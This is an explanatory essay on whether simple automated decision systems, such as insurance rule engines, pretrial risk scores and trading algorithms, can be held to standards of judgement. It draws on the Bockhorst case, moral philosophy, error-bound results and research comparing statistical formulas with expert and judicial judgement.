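# Judging simple automated systems by standards of sound judgement they cannot meet

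## What is a simple automated decision system, and what would judgement add to it?

A simple automated decision system applies fixed rules, or a fixed formula, to a short list of facts about a case. It produces a decision, or a number that somebody uses to make one. Lenders use such systems to turn down applications, courts use them to score defendants before trial, and traders use them to buy and sell. People criticise the results in the same words they use to criticise each other, calling a refusal unreasonable, a score unfair, or a sale careless. When applied to a person, these words imply that the person could have noticed what mattered and acted on it. A simple system can respond only to its inputs, which are the facts it receives about the case. So it is unclear what the criticism means, and whether its target is the system, the decision, or the people who built the system and put it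 to use.

A US federal appeals court faced a version of this problem in 1972, in a dispute over car insurance.

### State Farm v. Bockhorst

Judge Murrah (1972), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, took the facts from the trial court. Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had bought his policy in December 1968 through Richard Dame, State Farm's agent in the town of Stafford. The policy lapsed on 24 August 1969 because Bockhorst had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted Dame a cheque for six months' premium, then went to see him and told him about the accident. Dame picked up the letter at the post office at about 1 p.m. He told Bockhorst he was unsure whether State Farm would reinstate the policy, and sent the cheque on to the regional office in Columbia,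 Missouri, without saying that the accident had come before the payment or what time he had received it.

On the Monday, Dame reported the accident to State Farm's local claims adjuster, who investigated and phoned the claims superintendent in Columbia. Both doubted that Bockhorst had cover. The superintendent also warned his counterpart in the policy service division, where Dame had sent the cheque, that there was a question about this customer. Meanwhile, the policy service division entered the payment into its computer as usual. The computer had no input about the accident or the hour of payment and issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October. The company did not tell Bockhorst until 18 November that his cover could not have begun before 1 p.m. on the day of the accident.

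By then a third party was claiming more than $10,000, and State Farm asked the courts to declare that it owed nothing. It argued first that the reinstated policy was void because Bockhorst knew of the accident when he paid. Murrah replied that in the precedents for this, customers had hidden a loss from the insurer, and Bockhorst had hidden nothing. State Farm also argued that it had waived nothing, because under Kansas law a party waives a right only by giving it up intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. It said that the notice came from the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer", and that the staff who handled the payment learned of the accident only when they could no longer take the payment out of the machine.

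Murrah rejected this argument on both knowledge and intention. He held that the adjuster and the claims superintendent knew everything by 6 October, and that the company was responsible for what any of its branches knew. He also held that the company could have avoided sending the notice. State Farm conceded that nobody would have entered the payment into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident, and that if he had stated the hour, the policy would have restarted from that hour. The case is remembered for Murrah's sentence, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

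The line is better known than the reasoning, and less precise. "Man" could mean the programmers who let the policy start at 12:01 a.m. when no hour was given, or Dame, or the officials who knew for four days before the notice went out and did not stop it. The ruling rests mostly on the last two. State Farm had people capable of judgement on the case that week, and the notice went out even though they saw the difficulty at once.

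### How three simple systems work

State Farm's computer was probably close to what programmers now call a rule engine: software that stores rules of the form "when these conditions hold, take these actions". Drools' *Rule Language Reference*, the documentation for an open-source engine that businesses use, has an example from a loan service. In plain words it comes to three lines:

```
when  the applicant's age is under 21
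then  set "approved" to false
      set "explanation" to "Underage"
```

The engine keeps its rules in one store and the facts of the current case in another, the working memory. It looks for rules whose conditions match the facts and carries out, or "fires", one of them. If several rules match, a control mechanism picks one. Temple University's lecture notes *Knowledge-Based System* explain that firing a rule changes the working memory, which may satisfy the conditions of further rules, and that the cycle repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

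Such systems can perform very well. The same notes describe MYCIN, a medical program that used rules such as if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the suspected point of entry is the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, at a strength of 0.7, for a particular kind of bacterium. In a controlled test, MYCIN performed as well as specialists. But the program was interactive, and it relied on a person to form a suspicion about the point of entry and enter it as an answer.

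A scoring tool replaces the chain of rules with a sum. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which many American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial, relies solely on nine variables, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The nine include age at arrest, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and each carries points according to how strongly it went with the outcome in past cases. For the risk that someone will miss a hearing, APPR's *How the PSA Works* (APPR is Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that supports the tool) lists four of the nine. The calculation is short:

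```
add the points for a pending charge, any prior conviction,
    missed hearings in the past two years, and older missed hearings
convert the total to a scale from 1 to 6
```

The score goes to a judge, who weighs it with other information. APPR insists that the tool does not replace judicial discretion, but that discretion plays no part in calculating the score. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), assessors may use only administrative records and nothing the defendant tells them, so even a good explanation for missing a hearing cannot change the score. A missed hearing does not count if the defendant was in jail or prison at the time, because the designers anticipated that case and wrote a rule for it.

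Trading bots act on a market without waiting for anyone to read a score. One of the plainest on record belonged to a large investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on an American share index, on 6 May 2010. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports the regulators' account of the program, which amounts to this:

```
measure the volume traded in the previous minute
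sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of that volume
repeat until 75,000 contracts are sold
```

The program did not take into account the price or how long the sale was taking. It completed the order within 20 minutes, and regulators concluded that the sale set off that day's "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices. A human trader with the same order would have seen the price falling, but might not have stopped selling.

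These systems differ from ones that learn mainly in keeping their rules fixed, even when those rules come from data. Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The designers then fixed the points, so the same nine answers produce the same scores until somebody revises the tool. A learning system adjusts its own internal settings in response to examples, and may end up with a rule that nobody wrote and nobody can easily read. The distinction is not sharp, since engineers can freeze a learned model too. A rough test is whether a patient person could work out the system's results on paper. With the PSA they could, although APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error. People can therefore read a simple system before they use it, which matters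 for the "responsibility gap", the worry that a machine may cause harm that calls for blame when nobody meets the conditions for it.

### What sound judgement is

Sound judgement here means the ability to see which considerations count in a particular case and when a rule should not be applied. The part about rules goes back to Aristotle's account of equity in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

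Aristotle asks how we can praise both justice and the equitable person, who does not insist on the letter of the law, when the two seem to conflict. He answers that equity is a kind of justice that corrects legal justice. Laws are general, and on some subjects no general statement is right in every case, so lawmakers settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes go wrong. When it does, the right course is to say what the lawmaker "would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares this correction to the soft lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

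The rule behind Bockhorst's notice fits the description well. Starting cover at the beginning of the day of payment does no harm for nearly every customer, since few people crash and pay on the same day. Whoever wrote the rule would probably have made an exception for a customer who did. Aristotle adds that the error lies in the subject matter and that neither the law nor the lawmaker is at fault, which critics of automated decisions tend to overlook. A bad result in an odd case is therefore weak evidence that the designer was careless. But Aristotle defends the lawmaker on the assumption that someone will be available to correct the error. An organisation that sends out notices without anyone looking at them has removed that person, so it needs a different defence.

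Designers can write some exceptions into the rules, as with the defendant in jail, but they cannot list them all. Aristotle gives a practical reason in the *Rhetoric*, part of *The Complete Aristotle*: a lifetime would be too short to list even the kinds and sizes of weapon that can wound. Builders of rule-based systems ran into a related difficulty. Experts readily give rules for common cases but struggle to explain what they do in rare or ambiguous ones, according to IEEE's *Expert Systems*. Designers therefore get the least help with the cases where equity would be needed.

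In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant defined judgement as "the capacity to subsume under rules", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*. To subsume is to tell whether a given case falls under a given rule. He argued that rules alone cannot settle this. We could write a second rule stating when the first applies, but someone would then have to tell whether the case falls under the second rule, which would take a third, and so on without end. At some point a person must simply see that the case fits. Kant thought that practice could sharpen this talent but that instruction could not supply it, and that a doctor or a judge might know every rule in the field and still blunder for lack of it.

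A rule engine can apply "age under 21" without a regress of further rules only because it takes the age as given. Somebody has already determined the person's age and entered it in a field. The PSA manual shows what that can involve. It is a long set of rules for answering nine questions, with further answers about how to read the rules. One case concerns a person who is 21 according to their jail record and 31 according to their criminal history. The assessor should normally use the jail's date of birth unless there is "compelling evidence" against it, such as ten years of adult arrests, but no further rule settles what counts as compelling.

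So Kant's argument shows that a decision by rule depends on judgement that people exercise elsewhere, when they choose the inputs and when they fill them in. It does not show that machines cannot apply rules. Bovens and Zouridis found a shift of this kind in public offices that automated decisions on benefits, fines and taxes. Responsibility moved from the officials who met the public to the managers and computer experts who turned policy into decision trees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). Neither philosopher shows that people who have judgement will use it well, and State Farm's week in October 1969 is a good reason not to assume they will.

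### Who did what, and who owes what

To apply the claim that "it is man's fault", we need to distinguish the roles people play. The *designer* is the person or organisation that specifies and builds the system. In Bockhorst's case, that means whoever chose 12:01 a.m. as the default. The *deployer* decides to use the system on real cases and sets the conditions for its use. Here the deployer was State Farm, which let the computer reinstate policies in the ordinary course of business. An *operator* works with the system from day to day, often with little power to change it, like the staff in Columbia who entered the cheque. Dame, who supplied the facts but left out the two that mattered, had none of these roles.

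These people also have several kinds of obligation. One is *answerability*, which means being open to a demand to explain and justify a decision. Bockhorst could fairly ask State Farm why it took back cover that it had confirmed in writing, and State Farm could ask Dame why he had not written down the hour. Nobody could ask the computer such a question. A programmer could trace how it arrived at 12:01 a.m., which would explain the notice but not justify it.

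*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame for a wrong, and it requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three conditions on which most accounts of moral responsibility agree: the person had some causal control over the outcome, knew or could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The staff who entered the cheque are poor candidates for blame, since according to the trial testimony they did not yet know of the accident. Dame knew and could have added a line to his letter, although he did report the accident on the next working day. The superintendent of policy service is perhaps the most interesting candidate, because he had heard on the Monday that there was a question about Bockhorst. Even if nobody could pull the payment out of the computer, somebody could have held back an envelope or written to the customer.

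*Liability*, a legal duty to pay or make good, can exist without any of that. State Farm had to honour the policy although the trial court cleared everyone of fraud and nobody had to decide which employee was most to blame. *Accountability* means that someone must answer to others for a system's decisions and can face consequences. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, distinguishes it from liability because everyone else may feel let off once a court has found someone to pay, whereas accountability extends to everyone who contributed to the outcome. The judgment against State Farm settled who paid, but it did not require the company to make agents record the hour of payment or to give claims staff a way to stop a notice.

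With these terms in hand, the complaint that a machine decided badly turns out to hold three separate questions.

1. Was the decision bad? This is about the output, measured against whatever standard suits decisions of that kind. By an insurer's standards, backdating cover to before a known accident was a poor decision, whoever or whatever made it.
2. Did the machine fail? On the facts in the judgment it did not. It received a payment with no hour attached and did what its program prescribed.
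3. Who must answer? That depends on what people knew, what they could have changed and what role they had taken on.

State Farm mistakenly treated its answer to the second question as an answer to the third. It concluded that the reinstatement was nobody's decision because the computer had worked as built and could not have done otherwise with the inputs it had.

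## What is such a system unable to take into account, and what does that cost?

State Farm was right, at least, that its computer could not have treated Bockhorst differently from a customer who paid on the same day and had not crashed. We can state this limit exactly and calculate the fewest mistakes it forces a system to make.

### The least possible error

The system receives only a summary of the case, such as a code in a file or nine answers on a form, rather than everything that might matter to the decision. Its rule turns that summary into a decision, so two cases with the same summary get the same decision. If the standard demands different decisions, the rule gets at least one of them wrong. A cleverer rule would not help, because the summary omits the difference between the cases.

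We can count the mistakes by sorting the cases into groups with identical summaries. The system can give each group only one decision, which at best is right for the larger part of the group and wrong for the rest.

```
least possible number of errors
    = smaller part of group 1 + smaller part of group 2 + ...
```

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves this for lists of if-then rules and uses the result to shorten a computer's search for the best list. According to *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020), deciding at random within a group does not lower the expected loss either, however one measures losses. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) points out that a summary that is too simple limits prediction, however much computing power is available, although people may find it easy to enrich the summary.

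*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues, 2020) shows that summarising data can never lower the least possible error. In one of its examples, the summary drops the minus sign from every number, so 3 and −3 look the same. If the task is to tell negative numbers from positive ones, the summary no longer contains the information needed to do it.

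### What the errors cost

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claimants whose files carry the code "missed appointment" and are otherwise alike. Of these claimants, 900 had no good reason for missing their appointments and 100 were in hospital. The office must decide whether to sanction them by cutting their payments. Because the files are alike, any rule based on them must treat all 1,000 claimants the same way. The most accurate rule is therefore to sanction everyone, which is wrong for the 100 who were in hospital, or 10% of cases.

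That calculation treats all errors as equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) argues that one should choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, even if this means acting as if something less likely were true. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Suppose a wrongful sanction costs 20, a missed one costs 1, and a staff review costs 0.5 per case, with reviewers getting 10% of cases wrong in each group.

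| Policy | Wrongful sanctions | Missed sanctions | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Sanction nobody | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Refer every case to a person | 10 | 90 | 100 | 790, including 500 for the reviews |
| Add a "was in hospital" field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, plus the cost of collecting it |

Sanctioning nobody is now the best automatic rule, because it does less than half as much harm as sanctioning everyone, despite making nine times as many errors. This depends on counting a wrongful sanction as 20 times as bad as a missed one, which is a judgement about how bad it is to cut off a sick person's income. If it were 9 times as bad, the two rules would do equal harm, and at 5 times the office would do better to sanction everyone.

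The reviewers make 100 errors, as many as the rule that sanctions everyone, so a manager who compared error rates would conclude that they added nothing. They save money because only 10 of their errors affect people in hospital, but that advantage is easily lost. If they disbelieved half the hospital patients and got every other case right, their error rate would fall to 5% and the total cost would rise to 1,500. Even if errors were spread evenly, review would cost more than sanctioning nobody once the error rate passed about 14%.

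The hospital field splits the group in two, and each new group needs only one decision. This removes the errors if the field is accurate and being in hospital is the only good reason for missing an appointment. In a real office, someone would soon miss an appointment for another good reason.

### Four ways to fall short

The hospital case is an example of a missing input, a fact that somebody knows but that never reaches the system. People often know such facts, which can be useful even when those people are poor judges overall. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) shows that an expert who can observe something extra may add information that no algorithm could extract from its inputs, even if the expert predicts worse than the algorithm.

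In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) test whether experts can add information that algorithms lack. They find groups of cases that the available algorithms cannot usefully tell apart, then check whether the expert's opinions correlate with the outcomes within each group. When spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. An office that could find the groups where expert judgement helps would not have to pay for a review of every file.

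Sometimes the system has a fact but doesn't use it. A rule engine may hold an applicant's income in its working memory while the only rule that fires concerns age. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash ignored the price, which a market publishes alongside the volume. The formal limit is no excuse here, since the system could have done better with the inputs it already had. But leaving an input unused can also be the right choice. A lender may have good reason to hold an applicant's date of birth and sex for identification but keep one or both out of the score.

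An objective that omits something of value does harm even when every relevant fact is available. The simplest example is an objective that counts errors without regard to their severity. Elkan discusses a table, published with a set of German credit records, that sets the cost of lending to a bad customer at 5 and the cost of turning away a good one at 1. Elkan objects that the table measures these costs from inconsistent starting points, since a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whatever the customer would have done. The table also counts only the bank's losses, and adding more facts about applicants would not make it count the harm a refusal does to them.

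Finally, a system may have no way of noticing that a case is unusual. The psychologist Paul Meehl's example is a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema although he has just broken his leg. Rules that worked well on past cases can fail in this way. Rimanic and colleagues give an example in which a summary of the data records only whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. The summary separates two classes perfectly in the first data set but mixes them up in another, where both classes have points inside the circle. They prove that the extra error stays small if the new cases are sufficiently like the old ones, but a simple system usually has no way to measure that similarity.

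Designers can add checks that stop odd records, such as a file that gives a claimant's age as 210. These checks would not stop the record of a claimant who was in hospital, because it shows "missed appointment" like the other 999 records. A check on the whole batch might do better. If five times the usual number of people miss appointments on one morning, somebody should find out whether the buses were running.

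### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a more general version of this limit in 1956. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the situations it must handle. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states that if the thing to be controlled has ten states, the controller must be able to respond appropriately to each. If it can't, some of the variety carries over into the results. For example, if ten disturbances each need a different response to produce the same result, a controller with only two responses can at best reduce ten possible results to five.

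*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's statement that a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety". A channel is limited by its narrowest point, whether that is the information coming in or the responses going out. An office could give its program fifty possible responses, including a phone call and a later appointment, but if the program received the same code for all 1,000 claimants, it would still treat them alike. A full medical history would be equally useless to a program that could only issue sanctions.

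*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heater that lacks the variety it needs because it is too weak for a blizzard. The paper also distinguishes what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and applies the law of requisite variety to what it will do. On this view, State Farm as a company fell short, as well as its computer, because its procedures did not lead the staff who knew of the accident to hold back the notice.

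A simple system can ignore most of the world's variety without harm, so long as the differences it ignores do not call for different decisions. Ashby's law is easy to overstate here because, in his own examples, every disturbance needs its own specific response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) treats this as a serious limitation, since one large response can sometimes deal with a large disturbance based on only a rough description. After a flood, the benefits office could suspend sanctions across the district without finding out whose house was under water. It also does not need to distinguish pneumonia from a broken hip if both excuse a missed appointment.

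### Could the judgement be written down?

If missing fields cause the trouble, a designer might keep adding fields until no two identical records call for different decisions. This is possible in principle if, as most moral philosophers accept, two situations cannot differ morally without also differing in some other fact. An enormous table could then list every possible situation with its correct verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that such a table would not count as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. Nobody could write such a table either, so a designer needs to know whether something short enough to write could give the same verdicts.

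In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that rules cannot fully capture good judgement. He describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require, in a way that resembles perception. However subtly we tried to turn this sensitivity into rules, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Suppose a friend is in trouble on the night of a party. A good person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters and misses the party. McDowell calls this the perception of salience, and he denies that a ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could replace it.

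People resist this conclusion, he thinks, because they assume that consistent reasoning must follow a rule that someone could state. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil's earlier answers were compatible with this continuation. We rightly expect people not to do this, but our confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, so depending on it does not by itself make moral judgement arbitrary.

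This argument defends judgement well but is weaker against programmers, who can easily automate "add 2". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that if the argument holds wherever we apply concepts, it no longer threatens moral principles in particular. McDowell's earlier claim that exceptions will always turn up does count against programmers, but he presents it as something any unprejudiced person should find plausible and does not prove it.

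Jonathan Dancy holds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. He calls this the holism of reasons. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. A scoring tool that gives a past conviction the same points in every case is built on the opposite assumption, at least about what the score is meant to measure.

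A defender of rules can respond by adding conditions. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act was immoral, or unless someone extracted the promise by force, and the list has "no obvious stopping point". Dancy also objects that these conditions are different in kind from the original reason. The absence of force allows a promise to count as a reason, but is not itself a reason to keep the promise.

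One reply from generalists, who think morality does depend on principles, is that reasons can vary with context in an orderly way. If only a limited number of facts can cancel a reason, we can list them and write a rule that allows for them all. The Public Safety Assessment's exception for defendants in jail does this on a small scale. Dancy answers that principles that fit in this way would be "cosmic accidents".

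In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe how a verdict can change as we learn more facts. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Yet we learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases. From this they conclude, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, that right actions must have something in common that we learn to recognise.

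Dancy replies that we may learn typical features instead, as we learn the word "bird" from creatures that fly and can still apply it to penguins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly observes that the analogy does not show that "right" works like "bird". If it does, moral judgement would be beyond a short list of rules but not beyond computers, because some programs already classify a new case by its likeness to past ones.

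Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "and that's it". An action is wrong if it is a lie and no other principle, given the facts, overrides that verdict. The clause may rescue the idea that morality has principles, but a simple system can't apply it, because it can't check that nothing else in the case matters.

So even if the generalists are right, automation is safe only if the list of exceptions is short and a clerk can record each one. Automation could still work if Dancy is right, because a benefits office asks a much narrower question than how to live. It can list the common excuses, add a box marked "other reason", and send any file with that box ticked to a person.

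### Conforming to a standard without representing it

A system *conforms* to a standard when its decisions match what the standard requires. It *represents* a fact or a standard when some internal state varies with that fact or standard, so that its decisions can depend on it. The rule that sanctions everyone who misses an appointment conforms in 900 of 1,000 cases, but it represents nothing about illness. In a district where nobody who missed an appointment had an excuse, it would conform every time.

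It is not strange to meet a standard without thinking about it. McDowell mentions a lioness defending her cubs, whose behaviour we call courageous only by courtesy, because she does not act for the reason that the situation requires it. Investors do well if they buy low and sell high, but that is useless as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a diversified portfolio as a better guide, and an investor who followed it could meet the standard without ever thinking about buying low and selling high.

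In an extreme case, the summary could be just the correct answer. Rimanic and colleagues point out that this would lose no accuracy. Suppose a clerk reads each claimant's letter and ticks "good reason" or "no good reason", and the program sanctions everyone marked "no good reason". The program receives nothing about hospitals, children or buses, but if the clerk is always right, so is the program, because the clerk has already made the judgement.

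A hospital field lets the program represent one relevant fact, and its decisions will change accordingly if an epidemic doubles the number of patients. But the program does not represent the standard that makes being in hospital an excuse. If the legislature decided that caring for a sick child was also a good reason, the program would not change.

Designers can build in some standards as settings, like the dial on a thermostat. The benefits office could store the harm of a wrongful sanction as a number and have the program choose the less harmful rule. Raising the number from 5 to 20 could change the program's decisions without anyone rewriting it. In a limited sense, the program would represent how bad a wrongful sanction is, but only as a number someone else chose.

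Job seekers in Australia must meet obligations such as attending appointments, according to Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*. A 2022 change to the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling income support for a failure to meet these obligations. The computer system kept cancelling payments automatically, which affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful because the agencies had not made sure that their systems complied with the amended law. The employment department (DEWR) has since promised compensation and said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that human decision-makers would consider each job seeker's circumstances.

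## Do decisions get worse when a simple rule replaces judgement?

Psychologists have tested experts against formulas for more than seventy years, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. But Australia's parliament evidently expected officials who looked at a job seeker's circumstances to decide better than a program that could not, as most of us would.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. An expert can judge the facts, or they can be put through a formula. About 20 studies had compared the two methods by then, according to Grove and Meehl in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), and Meehl concluded that the studies strongly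 favoured the formula. In 1965 he could find only one study in which the experts had predicted better, and a colleague soon disputed that result.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others neither was clearly better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a summary of the same studies, according to which experts did better in no more than 5%. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula has the advantage of costing almost nothing to run.

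The formulas don't even have to be good ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, compared experts with formulas whose weights nobody had tried to optimise. One kind of formula put all the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally. Another used random weights, and people chose only whether each variable raised or lowered the forecast, so that better grades, for example, always raised it. The figures below are correlations between forecast and outcome, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

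| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases, tested on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis by a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of Illinois students, judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of Oregon students, judged by the admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

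Even the random weights beat the average judge in every row. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, but the pattern holds without it.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each, and then rated how severe each case was. Their severity ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

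The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts making important decisions should sometimes replace their own judgement with a formula "that a smart 8-year-old could solve", although finding the formula takes expertise.

A formula can predict better than a committee and still predict poorly. In Dawes's example, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with students' later ratings, and the committee's had a correlation of 0.2. A dean told Dawes that 0.4 was only twice 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation in the ratings was better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable.

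*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, made the same comparison for COMPAS, a commercial score used in courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Volunteers recruited online guessed whether 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years, based on seven facts about each defendant, such as age and criminal record. Individual volunteers were right about 62% of the time. The majority view of 20 volunteers on each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

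Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, then changed the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told their volunteers after every answer whether it was right, but judges find out months later, if ever. Without this feedback, volunteers did much worse than the algorithms. They also did worse than the algorithms when given more facts about each defendant, which should have helped if good judgement were a matter of considering more information. These results weaken the conclusion many readers had drawn from the original study, that the score was worthless because amateurs could match it. They don't undermine the two-variable formula, so a court that pays for a secret and elaborate score should at least know how much better it predicts than age and number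 of convictions.

### The broken leg

The best-known exception to Meehl's conclusion is his own example of a professor with a broken leg. Suppose the formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema, but an observer knows that his leg is broken. The observer should ignore the formula. No designer would have included a variable for broken legs, because too few cinema-goers have one for it to show up in the data, but anyone can see that the injury will probably keep him at home.

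The example is consistent with the research, because Dawes says only that experts have lost to formulas "when both are based on the same codable input variables", and the observer has an extra fact. That fact is also unusually good, since it is certain, easy to check and almost decisive. Meehl warned that experts who want to overrule a formula rarely have a fact this good.

Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer overrules it in 180. Each reversal corrects a mistake if the formula was wrong and adds one if it was right. If all mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer helps only if the formula was wrong in more than 90 of those 180 cases. The formula is wrong in only a fifth of all cases, so the reviewer has to pick cases where it fails more than two and a half times as often as usual. A reviewer who chose the 180 cases at random would correct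 36 mistakes and add 144, raising the total from 200 to 308.

The reviewer easily passes the test when someone has a broken leg, because the formula is wrong in nearly every such case, but probably fails it when acting on a bad feeling about someone.

Dawes came across a hospital in Ann Arbor that had stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. The errors were obvious because a person could see a fact that the formula left out. When clinicians misjudge a case, nobody is there to see what they missed, and they may never find out. People who compare formulas and clinicians by the mistakes they notice will therefore tend to prefer the clinicians.

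### When people may overrule the score

Bail courts show how often officials can tell a real exception to a rule from a hunch. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) used a simulation to suggest that a machine-learning model could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. But judges in real courts see a score and then decide for themselves. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the score when they overruled it.

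The details come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main results. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city used a simple points score, which predicted misconduct nearly as well as a machine-learning model. Judges overruled the score in 18% of cases. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before the case ended, which was the same risk the score was used to predict.

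Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone whose score fell below a given level. Angelova and colleagues used those judges' cases to estimate how all defendants with such scores would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge's results with those expected from releasing the same share of defendants by score, because a lenient judge will see more missed hearings than a strict one even if the lenient judge is no worse at predicting who will miss them.

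On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges seem to have done worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. The estimated figure would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody, so the people they held were on average safer than the ones they let go.

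This was a test of hurried judgement, not judgement at its best. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. They therefore had little chance to learn of an exceptional fact like the professor's broken leg. But many offices that promise human review offer review that is just as hurried, and the result is directly relevant to them.

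The other 10% of judges beat the score on both accuracy and fairness between racial groups. Judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second, so their success was not just luck. In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the score included. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, so a court would have to find its good judges by measuring their results.

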